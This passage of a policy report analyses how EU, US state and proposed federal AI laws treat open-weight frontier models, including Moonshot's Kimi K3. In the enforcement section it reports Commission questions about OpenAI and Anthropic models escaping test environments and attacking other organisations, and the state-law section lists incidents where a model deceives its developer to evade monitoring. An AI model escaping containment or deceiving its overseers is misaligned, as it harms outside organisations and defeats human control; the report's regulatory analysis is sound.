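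That gives developers of open models an unusual opportunity, since their models tend to be some months behind the best closed ones. Moonshot could cite the joint American and British tests, which placed K3 significantly below the frontier at cyberattack, and point out that K3's compute was at most modestly above the threshold. Moonshot's own published benchmarks, which show K3 level with leading closed models on other work, would weaken that argument. The argument also gets easier to make with time, even though a published model remains as dangerous as before. The Commission can still designate a model under the criteria in Annex XIII after accepting such an argument.

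Article 55 gives the provider of a systemic-risk model four main duties. The provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, in which testers look for weaknesses and ways to misuse it. It must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and document serious incidents and report them to the authorities, and protect the model and the physical equipment that holds it against attack.

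These duties are the same for models with open weights. The developer must assess and mitigate risks throughout the model's lifecycle, which under the guidelines begins with the main training run and includes the period when people are using the model. A serious incident can be a grave security breach at the developer, such as the theft of the weights, or harm that the model causes directly or indirectly, including death or the disruption of critical infrastructure. Once the weights are public, their theft is no longer a concern, but the developer must still report harm, which it has to learn about from someone else.

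### The Code of Practice

The Act states these duties in general terms. The details are in a voluntary Code of Practice that independent experts drafted and the EU published in July 2025. The Code's transparency and copyright chapters are for all providers of general-purpose models, and its Safety and Security chapter is for providers of models with systemic risk.

That chapter takes account of open release in several places. Signatories must choose safeguards that suit their planned release method and withstand adversarial pressure, including attempts to fine-tune them away. One example it gives is staged access, which can mean not offering the weights for download at first. Moonshot did something similar with K3, offering it only through its own service for eleven days before publishing the weights. That is long enough to discover obvious failures, but the delay isn't very useful unless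 the developer is willing to postpone or cancel publication.

The Code also requires signatories to protect a model's weights from theft until they publish the weights or securely delete them. A model is exempt from this requirement if it is less capable than a model whose weights are already available for download. The exemption is sensible with regard to theft, since a thief would gain little, but it also means that each strong open release can reduce the security that the Code requires for weaker closed models.

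The Code does not ban open release at any level of capability. A signatory must decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable. If its safeguards would not survive fine-tuning, an honest assessment would evaluate the model without them.

Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories to the Code. Mistral, a French company, became known for its open-weight models, and OpenAI, Google and Microsoft have each published open models alongside closed ones. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. Checking another developer's status involves both the Commission's published list and the chapters the company accepted, because a signatory can opt out of a chapter and then loses the benefit of the Code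 for the duties that chapter covers.

A developer that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties and must show by other means that it meets them. The European Commission suggests that such developers compare their measures with those in the Code, and warns that they may receive more requests for information and for access to their models. The Commission will focus on whether signatories follow the Code, and may take their commitments into account to reduce a fine.

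### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model itself, require safety measures, and order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover below €500 million, the higher figure is €15 million, so a laboratory that gives its models away and earns €100 million a year could face a fine of up to 15% of its turnover.

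Further rules on using these powers came into force on 10 August. They cover how a provider must give access to a model, how the Commission chooses independent experts, and how it conducts proceedings that may lead to a fine, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*. Access is simpler for open weights because the Commission can download the model like anyone else. Evaluating the model still requires expertise and computing power, and the evaluation unit has 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

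According to the European Commission's answer page *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, the AI Office prefers to start with informal "technical compliance dialogues" and reserves its formal powers for when these are not enough.

It nevertheless sent its first formal requests within weeks. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

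About ten companies with the most advanced models received requests for information on safety, and about twenty received requests on copyright and training data, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told TVN24 in *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The safety questions covered security, independent outside evaluation, and the monitoring of models already on the market. The copyright questions went to companies that had neither published a detailed summary of their training content nor taken part in the informal talks. Open-weight developers are not exempt from publishing that summary, so the Commission could pursue one for failing to do so without first settling whether its model carries systemic risk.

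Several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). Since many leading Chinese developers publish their weights, at least one open-weight developer probably received a request. But Virkkunen has confirmed only OpenAI and Anthropic by name, and a request for information is not a finding of wrongdoing. The Commission has not singled out any open-weight release, including K3, in its announcements.

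The most advanced cases concern closed models. On 6 November the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other organisations. Virkkunen told ECO in *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents had occurred and which were in Europe. Both companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission had learned of some cases from the press. Newsit's *Η Κομισιόν βάζει στο «στόχαστρο» OpenAI και Anthropic για κυβερνοεπιθέσεις*, relaying a Bloomberg report from early December, said that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies that month or in January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent requests and was assessing the answers.

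These cases are a discouraging precedent for open weights. OpenAI and Anthropic ran the models on their own systems and kept records, but the Commission still struggled to get a complete account of what happened. If someone running a private copy of K3 caused a similar incident, Moonshot might know no more about it than the Commission did.

### Releases that are open in name only

Critics say the exemption for open models rewards releases that are open in name only. A developer can qualify by publishing the weights, a description of the architecture and instructions for use. The developers of *K2-Horizon* also published their training data, logs and code, but the model gets no more relief than one released without any of these.

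The official justification does not answer this objection well. The Act's recitals presume that an open-source model with public weights ensures "high levels of transparency and openness", which is supposed to make the documentation duties unnecessary. Yet the European Commission acknowledges that such a release may reveal little about the training data, and gives this as the reason for keeping the copyright duties. The same reasoning could apply to testing, because a regulator cannot learn from the weights what tests the developer ran or what it found, but could learn this from the waived documentation.

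The exemption's benefit is fairly small, though. It spares a developer two sets of documents and the cost of a representative, and a volunteer project needs that relief more than a large company does. The licence test is also stricter than the criticism implies, since it excludes licences that are limited to research or require large users to negotiate, and no licence exempts a model in the systemic-risk class.

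The exemption is most questionable for capable models below the compute threshold, and Kimi K2.5 appears to be one. If Moonshot released such a model on K2's terms, it would probably not have to document its tests for the AI Office or appoint anyone in the EU to answer questions. Requiring exempt developers to publish their training data would make the term "open source" more accurate, but regulators would learn little about what an attacker could do with the model. Keeping the duty to document evaluations would give them that information more directly, and a company able to train such a model could easily afford it.

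## What California, New York and Illinois require when the weights are published

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois apply in the same way whether a developer publishes a model's weights or keeps them on its own servers. None of the three exempts open-source models or adds a duty for a release that the developer cannot reverse. The laws require a developer to publish information about its model and report the most serious incidents, but none forbids a release on the ground that the model is too dangerous.

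Kimi K3 is probably below the compute threshold in all three states' laws. They would matter if an American company published a larger model, unless Congress had overridden them by then.

### Duties, dates and penalties

Governor Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Morrison Foerster, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature to rewrite it. She signed the rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois enacted SB 315 on 6 July 2026, after the state's House passed it by 110 votes to none (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Illinois is the only state that requires independent audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026).

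New York and Illinois reuse much of California's wording, so the laws are easy to compare. The main terms below come from the copy of California's Act in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53*, 2025); New York's amending bill, as printed in January (New York State Senate, 2026); and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
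|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with some duties from 2028 |
| Report on each new model (all frontier developers) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incident reports (all frontier developers) | Within 15 days of discovery | Within 72 hours of a determination or reasonable belief | Within 72 hours of a reasonable belief |
| Published safety framework (large developers) | Yes | Yes | From 1 January 2028 |
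| Independent audit (large developers) | No | No | Every year from 1 January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement and fee (large developers) | No | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Maximum penalty (large developers) | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

In a disclosure statement, a company tells the state who owns it and whom to contact. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer $1,000 a day for failing to file one. All three laws require any frontier developer to alert the authorities within 24 hours of discovering that an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

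Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) gives 2027 as the start date for the disclosure statement and whistleblower protections, and 2028 for the framework and audits. The Illinois Act sets no later date for model reports or incident reports, so those presumably also start in 2027.

The safety framework is the most demanding of these documents. In it, a large developer explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does to reduce the risk, how it uses outside evaluators, and how it reviews all this before deploying the model. The developer chooses its own thresholds, and the state can then fine it for not following them. If a company's framework ruled out publishing the weights of any model above a certain capability, that rule would bind the company until it changed the framework. But the company has 30 days after a material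 change to publish and justify the new version, so on that wording it could relax the rule and publish the weights before explaining the change.

The Illinois audit checks whether the developer followed the Act's rules on frameworks and model reports, and how good its internal controls are. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the result. Because the audit is annual, it may come months after the weights are published. It can expose a developer that ignored its own framework, and that might deter later careless releases, but it cannot reverse a release already made.

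### Publishing weights as deployment

A developer must publish a report on a model if it "deploys" the model. All three laws define deploying as making the model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Uploading the weights plainly meets this definition. The definition fits open weights better than it fits a chatbot, because a chatbot's users cannot copy the model.

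The laws exclude access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model, so a developer can send weights to a testing institute before release without triggering the duty. Illinois also excludes access given mainly for "researching" the model. A developer could argue that a release restricted to academics requires no report in Illinois, even though any of them could pass the weights on. That argument would not work for a public download that permits commercial use.

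None of the texts contains an open-source exemption. New York exempts the Empire AI research consortium, and accredited universities in the state when they do academic research, but neither exemption depends on a licence. California's Act mentions open source only where it requires the state's technology department to consult "the open-source community" about future changes to the definitions. Because the laws do not address licences, the ordinary duties apply in full, and a developer does not need the close reading of licence terms that EU law requires.

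### What the laws omit about irreversible release

The closest any of the three laws comes to distinguishing open from closed release is in requiring a large developer's framework to cover how it protects "unreleased model weights" from theft and tampering. A developer therefore doesn't have to guard weights it has already published. But the laws require no other safeguard in place of that protection, such as testing a copy that has been fine-tuned to remove its refusals, or running the model on the developer's own servers for a trial period before release.

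This omission matters most when a developer releases a model in stages. A report is due when a developer deploys "a new frontier model or a substantially modified version" of an existing one. If a company sells access through its servers, files its report and later publishes the same weights, the model is neither new nor modified, so the laws require no second report on a literal reading. The first report may summarise a risk assessment that relied on classifiers and account bans, which will not apply to people who download the weights.

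A state attorney general could make two arguments against that reading. The first is that publishing the weights is a further deployment, so a large developer would have to follow whatever its framework requires before deployment. The second is that leaving the old report uncorrected might break the rule against misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Both arguments are reasonable, but a court might reject them. The statute would have settled the matter if it had required a new assessment before publication.

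### Incidents involving downloaded copies

The laws require developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident". One is when someone accesses, modifies or steals the weights without authorisation and this leads to death or injury. An open licence authorises most access and modification, so this will rarely apply after release. Another is when a model deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, which is hard to apply to a copy that the developer does not monitor. A third is when loss of control of a model causes death or injury, but the laws do not specify whose control counts.

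That leaves harm from a "catastrophic risk", which is probably the most relevant category for open weights. The harm must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evaded its developer's or user's control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime "with no meaningful human oversight". One of the main worries about open models is that criminals will use modified versions as hacking tools. But a criminal who directs the model throughout is overseeing it, so the attack would probably not count, however much damage it did.

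The definition also addresses part of the argument about marginal risk by excluding risk from information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model. A developer can therefore discount what anyone could read in a textbook, but not a danger on the grounds that a rival's open model already offers the same help. Without that limit, open developers might make this argument for every release.

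Even a reportable incident may go unreported, because the deadlines depend on what the developer knows and the laws do not require it to keep track of downloaded copies. Members of the public can also file reports, and the state may be more likely to learn of an incident from them. Hochul's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), said that when an unaffiliated third party had modified a model, the developer's report could describe the limits of its knowledge. The January print of the amending bill has no such wording. A developer can presumably still report that it knows little, but the bill does not expressly say that such a report will satisfy the law.

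New York preserves a large developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible for a harm. That would help a developer that publishes its weights more in an ordinary lawsuit than under the RAISE Act, which penalizes missing documents, unreported incidents, false statements and breaches of the framework, regardless of who caused the harm.

### Two developers with the same model

Two hypothetical American companies each train a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and publish the weights in March 2028 for anyone in the three states to download. The models are equally capable, but one company has annual revenue of $2 billion and the other $100 million.

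The larger company must already have a published framework and current disclosure statements in New York and Illinois. It must review its risk assessments and safeguards as its framework describes. By the day of release, it must publish a report summarizing those assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Illinois requires the summaries in a machine-readable format. The company can redact details for public safety. It may publish the weights even if the assessments show that a fine-tuned copy could help someone make a biological weapon, as long as its framework allows it. It must also hire an auditor every year and keep the unredacted audit report for as long as the model "is deployed plus 5 years". Illinois does not explain when deployment ends for a model that other people keep sharing after the developer has removed its own download.

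The smaller company also has to publish a report, but it only has to give the company's website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. An ordinary model card would be enough. The company does not have to assess catastrophic risk. This lighter report for developers under $500 million was one of the late changes to SB 53, according to a California State Assembly committee analysis.

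Both companies must report it if they learn that someone has used their model to build a weapon that seriously injures 60 people. But the civil penalties in all three laws apply only to large developers, so the smaller company could fail to report without facing one. A state might try to enforce the duty through general laws against unlawful business practices, since the Acts leave other legal duties in place. California's whistleblower provisions are easier to enforce, because a safety employee can sue even a small frontier developer for retaliation.

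These penalties are small for the larger company, despite its list of duties. A $1 million penalty is 0.05% of its annual revenue, compared with 0.2% for a company just above the revenue threshold. The damage to its reputation if it were caught ignoring its own framework may be a better deterrent. Companies that only host either model have no duties under the RAISE Act because they are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

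California's legislators knowingly left smaller companies mostly alone. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed. Waiting to legislate is riskier for open models than for closed ones, because a later law would come too late for copies already in circulation.

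### SB 1047 and the duties that later laws dropped

California's legislature had earlier passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in September 2024. It covered models above the same compute threshold if they cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have had to be able to carry out a "full shutdown". Before releasing it, the developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent critical harms, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon, and could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling them. The bill extended these duties to "derivatives", which included exact copies of the model and many versions that other people had fine-tuned.

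Open developers objected that they could not switch off copies on other people's computers. That objection was valid for early drafts, so the legislature limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives "controlled by a developer". They also objected that they could not be responsible for what strangers did to those copies, and this still applied to the final bill. If fine-tuning could easily remove a dangerous model's safeguards, the developer might have had no way to comply except by keeping the weights private. Whether that was a flaw depends on whether the state should ever prevent an open release. In his veto message, Newsom objected instead that the bill concentrated on the largest and most expensive models and could miss dangerous smaller ones.

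The New York State Senate's first draft of the RAISE Act took a similar approach. It required developers to describe how their tests assessed whether someone could modify the model in a way that increased the risk of critical harm. It limited the security duty to models "within the large developer's control", which avoided the problem that SB 1047 had run into. According to JD Supra, the Act also prohibited deployment that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". The 2026 amendment replaced that version with one based on SB 53, removing both the prohibition and the explicit test for modification. The final Act also lacks the third-party audits of earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

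None of the three current laws requires a developer to be able to shut a model down or to take care that other people's derivatives are safe. Removing the shutdown duty made little difference, because it no longer applied to downloaded copies. Removing the requirement to test for modification was a greater loss, because a developer can run this test before publication, and the results would show what the model could do without its safeguards.

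### Independent verification in California

California added two laws on outside assessment in September 2026. SB 813 gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for "independent verification organizations", which assess the risks of AI models. Developers do not have to use one (GovBuddy, *SB 813*, 2026). AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. Unlike Illinois, California will not require developers to hire an outside assessor, but Illinois will have no state list of approved auditors.

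SB 813 could still affect a developer that gets sued. In a case over harm from developing, modifying or using an AI model, an audit of the model to a recognised standard will be relevant but not conclusive evidence. An open developer could use the audit to show that it had been careful before release. The evidence would be much weaker if the harm came from a modified copy and the auditor had tested only the original.

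## US federal testing and the bills before Congress

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 FLOP and the results of their safety tests. It also commissioned a study of open weights, which the Commerce Department published in 2024. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

No federal law requires a developer to test a frontier model before releasing it. The government's voluntary testing programme reportedly leaves out open-weight models. Several bills in Congress would go further. The most important, the FRONTIER Act, has no exemption for open weights, but Kimi K3 is probably below its compute threshold.

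### The June order and the August framework

Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that invites companies to submit their most advanced models for government review before release. The government can ask for access during the 30 days beforehand. On 4 August, White House officials described the testing rules to staff from Meta, Anthropic, Google, Nvidia and OpenAI at a closed meeting. They did not publish the rules, so outsiders know about them only from people who spoke anonymously to reporters.

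The reports agree that the tests leave out open-weight models, but differ on which ones. Bloomberg's report, published in The Straits Times as *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*, is about models from Chinese companies. Reuters, in The Business Times' *Trump advisers tell AI firms open-weight models will not be put through*, describes a general exemption and gives two American examples, Nvidia's Nemotron and Meta's Llama. Politico's *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) also describes a general exemption. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), from the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, summarizes American coverage, including the Wall Street Journal's, and refers to American open-weight models.

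These accounts are compatible if the tests apply only to closed American models with the most advanced hacking abilities, which is how Xinhua summarises the rule. An American open model would then be exempt because it is open, and a Chinese open model would be exempt because it is both open and not American. Bloomberg and the Journal would each have described part of the same exemption. This is only an inference, but it fits all four reports better than assuming that one of them is wrong.

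Xinhua adds that an open-weight model might still face review if its capabilities later improved sharply. If so, the exemption depends partly on open models being less capable, and an American company could not rely on it when releasing a much stronger model. The review would have to happen before the release to have much effect.

Several details that a developer would need are unknown:

- how the framework defines an open-weight model;
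- whether a model counts as closed if the company sells access first and publishes the weights later, as Moonshot did with K3;
- which test results make a model "most advanced", a point on which, according to Xinhua, companies and the White House may disagree;
- whether officials have changed the exemption since August, which they could do without announcing it.

A developer planning a release should therefore ask the government directly rather than rely on press reports from August. The programme is voluntary, so a company that declines to take part breaks no law. Xinhua reports that some industry representatives still think it would be risky to release a model without the review.

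The government can still test open models in other ways despite the exemption. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, examined K3 with its British counterpart before Moonshot published the weights. But no public rule specifies when an open-weight developer should offer a model for testing, or what should happen if the results are alarming.

### The September accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed a White House accord on advanced AI. The signatories include Meta and Nvidia, which publish open-weight models, but not Moonshot. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. These reported terms do not mention open weights. The accord is voluntary and legally unenforceable, so it could not stop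 a signatory from publishing a dangerous model even if the full text discussed open weights.

### How the FRONTIER Act developed

The FRONTIER Act began as part of a much larger proposal. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have required frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to hire licensed auditors every six months, and would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). It would also have given CAISI a statutory basis and authorised $100 million a year for it (FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*).

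More than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing the limits on state law, according to Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. Obernolte and Trahan then put the safety provisions into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, which the foundation supports, and introduced it on 23 July as H.R. 9925. The bill would block fewer kinds of state law than the draft, but it would block them permanently. It would also give the main supervisory role to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security instead of CAISI.

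### What the bill would require before publication

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of any tiers below it. The bill counts revenue over 36 months, so the $5 billion threshold for a "very large" developer is equivalent to about $1.7 billion a year.

| Power or duty | Developers covered | Effect on a published model |
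|---|---|---|
| Public report on a new or substantially modified model | All frontier developers | Due no later than the release; publishing the weights can require a new report |
| Incident reports within 72 hours | All frontier developers | Depends on the developer learning what happened to a copy |
| Safety framework, annual compliance audit and registration | Large and very large | Must cover how the developer decides whether to release the model |
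| Assessment by a licensed verifier at least every six months | Very large | Can lead to recommendations, but not a veto on release |
| Emergency order | All frontier developers | Can stop a planned release, but cannot recall copies |

Like the state laws, the FRONTIER Act counts publishing a model's weights as deploying the model. The state laws probably don't require a second report when a company publishes the weights of a model it already sells access to. The FRONTIER Act does require one, because it lists "releasing a model weight" as an example of a substantial modification.

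However, the change must be significant enough to require a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A developer could argue that its original assessment had already considered open release. The Under Secretary would have 180 days after enactment to write criteria for such cases, and could settle this by stating that the first publication of a frontier model's weights always qualifies.

Even then, the developer could publish the report and the weights at the same time, because the bill requires no waiting period or government approval. A lowest-tier developer's report could also contain about as little as a report under the state laws. It must include risk assessments only if the developer carried them out under a safety framework, which only developers in the higher tiers must have.

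The FRONTIER Act would be stricter on penalties than the state laws. California, New York and Illinois can fine only large developers under their frontier AI laws. The bill would allow fines of up to $1 million per violation for any frontier developer, and each day would count as a separate violation. A small developer that published weights without the report could therefore face a large fine.

A developer in the two higher tiers would have to publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework would cover mostly the same topics as those required by state law, but the Under Secretary would also set minimum requirements and review them every year. Those requirements could include a test that matters for open releases, such as measuring what a model can do after someone has trained it to stop refusing requests.

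These duties apply only to models above the compute threshold, so even a very large company could publish a smaller open model without assessing it under the framework. The bill requires the Under Secretary to consider improved algorithms when reviewing the threshold, but allows only increases. King supports the bill but wants the threshold to be adjustable in both directions, with benchmark scores as an alternative test. Such a test could cover a model like K3, depending on which benchmarks the department chose.

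### Licensed verifiers

The bill would make very large developers hire an independent verification organisation, a private assessor licensed by the Commerce Department. Like an ordinary compliance auditor, the verifier would check whether the company followed its own framework. It would also judge whether the framework and the company's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks.

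For an open release, a verifier would have to weigh the benefits of wide access against the company's loss of the ability to monitor use and ban accounts. It could recommend that the company test a fine-tuned copy or keep the weights private. The company would have 14 days to describe how it had responded or planned to respond, and the verifier would then have seven days to say whether that was adequate. The Under Secretary would receive both the verifier's report and its opinion on the response. But the bill does not explicitly require the company to carry out the recommendations, so a company could publish weights against its verifier's advice. The advice would mostly be useful as evidence for the government or the public.

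Timing is another weakness. Reports are due at least every six months, and a company could publish weights between them. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time, but would have to know about the planned release to order one before publication. Very large developers would also have until about the middle of 2028 to hire verifiers if the bill became law at the end of 2026 and the department used its full 180 days to write the licensing rules.

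### Incidents involving copies

The FRONTIER Act covers cyberattacks by criminals who use an open model as a tool, which the state laws probably don't cover. Its harm threshold is the same as theirs, but its definition of catastrophic risk includes help with developing or releasing a "cyber weapon", whether or not a person directs the model.

The definition's clause on weapons covers only help that is not "publicly available". Elsewhere, the definition says that information is not exempt merely because another foundation model provides it, but the weapons clause has no such limit. A developer might therefore argue that its model adds nothing if people can already download another model that gives the same help. The drafters probably did not intend this, and they could prevent it by repeating the limit in the weapons clause.

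Some other incidents would be reportable even if nobody was hurt. One is unauthorised modification of a model's weights. A permissive licence authorises most changes, but a developer with a licence like K3's might have to report a large host that modified the model without the required agreement. Another reportable incident is "loss of control", which the bill does not define. It presumably means a model that escapes or acts against instructions, since a developer that publishes weights chooses to give up control of the copies.

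### Emergency orders

The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. This is the only power in the bill that could directly prevent an open release. A provisional order could take effect before the Secretary makes a full finding, and could last 45 days. If the danger is too urgent to allow the usual notice and opportunity to fix the problem, the Secretary could skip both. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after a new finding.

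An order issued before publication would require the developer to keep the weights private. The fine for disobeying is up to $10 million a day, and a willful violation can bring up to ten years in prison. An order issued after publication could require the developer to take down its download and stop serving the model, but it would have little effect on copies elsewhere.

Under the section on modified models, an order would automatically cover fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of a model, as well as new models trained substantially on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and people who know about the order and act together with them. A company that hosts the developer's official download might be acting together with the developer, but an independent company that downloaded the weights months earlier and sells its own version probably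 would not be.

The Secretary could also serve a separate order on the independent company, but only if that company was itself a frontier developer. The bill is unclear about who counts as one. It includes the computation from a model's original training as well as later fine-tuning, so on one reading anyone who fine-tunes a published model above the threshold becomes a frontier developer. The narrower reading, that a company must have used that much computation itself, is more likely. Representative Scott Franklin, one of the bill's sponsors, described it as covering a "handful of companies" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. On the narrower reading, the government would have no emergency power over most of those who modify published models.

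The bill would also bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other law to restrict a frontier developer's model on the grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. This would give American open-weight developers some protection from ad hoc restrictions. It probably would not protect Moonshot, because K3 appears to fall below the compute threshold, and it would not prevent sanctions for other reasons, such as alleged technology theft.

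### What states could no longer require

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside assessment, or incident reporting. Rep. Trahan's office says the clause targets the existing laws in California, New York and Illinois. A state could argue that obligations already in force are not "new", but the clause also forbids states to enforce such laws, and the sponsors' explanation would count against the state.

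For open models, the most important part of this clause is its definition of a developer. The bill's own duties begin at 10^26 FLOP, but its limits on states protect anyone who builds or owns an AI model of any size. A state could not require the developer of a capable model below the threshold to publish its biological risk tests, and the FRONTIER Act would not require this either. California's legislature said in SB 53 that it might need to regulate smaller companies later, but the FRONTIER Act would prevent it from doing so through disclosure or audit requirements.

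States would keep their general laws, such as those on negligence or consumer protection, and could regulate the people who use AI systems. They might also still be able to ban a dangerous release, because a simple ban does not clearly fall within any of the three areas. If so, a state could ban the release of a model but could not demand the test results that would show whether the ban was necessary.

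### Whether the bill burdens open releases

Some supporters of open models think the bill threatens them. *AI #179 Part 2*, a newsletter by thezvi that favours stricter AI rules, describes one early critic who conceded that the bill would not end open-source AI but objected that a regulator could change the bill's thresholds. thezvi replies that no bill can deal with catastrophic risks and also guarantee that anyone may publish any model. He had not yet read the whole bill when he wrote this.

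The Under Secretary can only raise the thresholds, which would release more developers from the bill, so the text does not support the objection about them. Open developers have more reason to worry about the minimum requirements for safety frameworks, because a hostile official might try to write requirements that few open releases could meet, although a developer could challenge them in court. The emergency power could also block a particular release, at least temporarily.

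The bill would place some burden on open models. An American company that published the weights of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP would have to file the same paperwork as a closed developer of the same size, and might need to file a second report when it released the weights. This burden is modest for a company that can afford such a training run. For now the bill would affect few open releases, because most open models are below the threshold.

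Other bills are more explicit about openness, and they take different approaches:

- S. 2938 would create a testing programme in the Energy Department for models above 10^26 FLOP, as Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes. Its definition of deployment expressly includes releasing an open-source system (Congress.wiki).
- H.R. 8094 would exempt fully open-source models from its disclosure rules, according to LegiSletter's *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026* (2026).
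- The AI Kill Switch Act would require some companies to be able to shut down a model or cut off customers. thezvi notes that it covers only hosted models.

The Kill Switch Act avoids giving open developers a duty they could not perform. The drawback is that if two models are equally dangerous, the duty would apply only to the one its developer can still control.

### The Open-Source AI Leadership Act

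The Open-Source AI Leadership Act, H.R. 10152, is mainly an industrial policy bill. It would direct the Commerce Department to promote American open models, identify what prevents people from adopting them, and publish assessments of models from foreign adversaries, according to *Rep. Gabe Evans’ Open-Source AI Leadership Act Passes Energy & Commerce Subcommittee* (2026), from Evans's office. A "qualified" open model must come from an American person or company that a foreign adversary does not control.

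Evans, the bill's sponsor, says that it includes "common sense consumer protections", but all the duties his office describes fall on the Commerce Department, not on developers. An American company could receive the department's support without testing a model, reporting incidents or preserving any safeguards. Moonshot would have no safety duties under the bill either, although K3 would be an obvious subject for one of the department's assessments.

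The assessments could still be useful. The department would examine foreign models for censorship, risks to users' data, weak safeguards against misuse, and dangerous chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities. It would then compare them with American open models, but only on adoption, cost, capability and performance. As described, the bill does not require the same safety assessment for American models.

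*Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, published by the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill of "blatant double standards". The newspaper has an obvious interest in defending Chinese models, and some of the bill's concerns, such as censorship, do depend on where a model comes from. But the criticism is fair on misuse, because a person who removes a model's safeguards to build a weapon gets the same help whether the developer is in Beijing or California. Testing Chinese and American models the same way would make the reports more useful to anyone choosing between them.

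### Status in December 2026

Neither bill appears to have passed the House by early December. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the FRONTIER Act after 23 July, when the House sent it to two committees, but that record dates from September. On 17 September, Obernolte said he hoped for a hearing in November. He also said the sponsors might combine the bill with related ones for a floor vote in December (Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

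The Open-Source AI Leadership Act moved faster at first. Evans introduced it on 27 August, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152* (2026), and a House subcommittee approved it five days later. It still needed approval from the full Energy and Commerce Committee before going to the House floor.

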